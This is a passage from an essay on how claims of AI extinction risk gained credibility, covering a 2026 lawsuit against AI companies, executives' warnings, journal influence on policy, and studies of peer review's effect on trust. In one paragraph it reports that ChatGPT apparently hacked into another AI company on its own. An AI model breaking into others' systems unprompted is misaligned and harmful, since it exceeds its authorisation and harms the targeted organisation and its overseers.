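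On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them developing or releasing new models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The groups cite cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, and the companies' own statements that their technology might someday destroy humanity (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They object in the complaint that no other industry is allowed to treat unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all".

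The sources cited in a lawsuit are a biased sample of what people find convincing. Courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements against it, and a company that has warned of a danger can't easily claim not to have known about it. Even a good article by an outside philosopher would serve neither purpose. Still, the case shows how much the available sources had changed since 2002, when somebody who wanted to claim that AI might cause extinction had to cite a philosopher in a transhumanist journal. In 2026 they could cite the chief executives of the companies building it.

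The plaintiffs could also point to incidents. Swenson reported that in July OpenAI's ChatGPT had hacked into another AI company on its own. This was far from a takeover, but it was the kind of real-world evidence that RAND had found missing two years earlier. *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement by Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, names bioweapons and cyberattacks, which a judge can understand without any theory of superintelligence.

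Company leaders' warnings have weaknesses of their own as evidence. Describing a product as dangerously powerful can attract investors, and regulation can hurt smaller rivals more than the company asking for it. Knowing about AI also doesn't make these leaders good at estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster, and a warning alone doesn't explain how one would happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) noted that prominent people were worried about extinction but found few concrete, step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could lead to it. The policy journals could have published such accounts, and Baum's 2024 article in *Risk Analysis* was a start.

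### Had the journals prepared the ground?

Defenders of the journals can reply that ChatGPT made people ask whether AI was dangerous, and that researchers could answer quickly because they had worked on the question for twenty years. On this view, reference lists don't show most of the journals' influence, because officials and executives had absorbed the ideas long before and no longer remembered where they came from.

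Government bodies in Britain and the United States were discussing existential risk before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In 2014 the British government's chief scientific adviser published a chapter on it by two Oxford researchers, Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord. The US National Intelligence Council discussed existential risks in *Global Trends 2040*, its 2021 report on the future, which according to RAND was the first in the series to do so. The US Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* is dated 23 June 2022, so some American legislators must have taken the subject seriously before the public did. The COVID-19 pandemic could explain much of their interest, since it had just shown how badly governments prepare for rare disasters.

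The 2023 statement also used the phrase "global priority", which appears in the title of Bostrom's *Global Policy* article, but the phrase is common enough that this may be a coincidence. There is better evidence that his book *Superintelligence* was influential. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI, that it was the best thing he had seen on the subject. Oxford University Press published the book in 2014, after Bostrom had spent years developing its ideas in articles, talks and informal papers. The articles may have improved the book and helped to establish him as an academic, but we don't know how much worse the book would have sold without them.

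The phrase "existential risk" in a government speech doesn't prove that the journals had any influence, because a speechwriter could have picked it up from a book, a podcast or a colleague. A distinctive argument would be much better evidence. For example, if a government paper from before December 2022 had argued that openness might make an AI race more dangerous, the race model would be a plausible source. Historians could also ask the staff who drafted the 2022 law what they had read, and compare early drafts with the articles they named. If the staff remembered briefings from researchers but no articles, the journals might still have helped those researchers get the meetings. If they remembered only the pandemic, the claim that the journals had prepared the ground would be much weaker.

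### What a peer review label does

Experiments can test part of this more directly. Researchers show people the same finding, randomly tell some that it has passed peer review and others that it hasn't, and then ask how credible it is.

Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Simone Dohle published five studies in 2022 on whether people in Germany and the United States find psychological research less credible when it has not been peer reviewed. In the first two, non-scientists found preprints as credible as peer-reviewed articles. In the later studies, readers rated preprints as less credible after they were given a short explanation of peer review and told that the preprints had not been through it. The public apparently gives little credit for peer review unless someone explains it, and news stories about AI rarely do.

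People generally respond to scientific authority. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues showed 10,195 people in 24 countries impressive-sounding but meaningless statements, attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. In every country, people found the scientist more credible on average. This fits the reception of the 2023 statement, whose signatories many people recognised as leading scientists. The finding is also a warning, because participants gave credence to meaningless statements.

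Officials may behave differently from the public. Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and valued studies with larger samples more. The researchers also told a random group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, which made those mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. So research can change what governments do, at least when the policy is cheap and already tested, but few proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe are both.

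None of these experiments was about AI, and the one that studied officials did not vary whether the research was peer reviewed. A more direct test would show civil servants the same page on AI takeover, attributed at random to *Risk Analysis*, arXiv or the head of an AI company, and ask whether they would put it in a briefing for their minister.
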